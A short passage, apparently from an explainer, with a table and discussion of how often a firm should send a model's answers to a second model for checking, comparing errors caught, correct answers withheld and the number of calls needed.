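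| When the firm consults the other model | Questions sent | Errors released | Answers released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 130 | 900 | 14.4% |
| Samples vary moderately | 300 | 88 | 789 | 11.2% |
| Samples agree | 600 | 82 | 798 | 10.3% |
| Both | 900 | 40 | 687 | 5.8% |

Consulting when the samples vary moderately finds more errors per question sent, because errors are more common in that group. It catches 42 wrong answers but withholds 69 right ones, and it releases all 60 confident errors. Consulting when the samples agree catches 48 of the confident errors and withholds 54 right answers, but it needs twice as many calls and releases all 70 errors in the group with moderate variation.

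The better choice depends on how common confident errors are and how often the other model contradicts them. The firm can measure both by running the other model once on all its held-out questions. If that model is another adapter on the same base and contradicts only a fifth of the confident errors, the 600 calls will catch 12 of them instead of 48.
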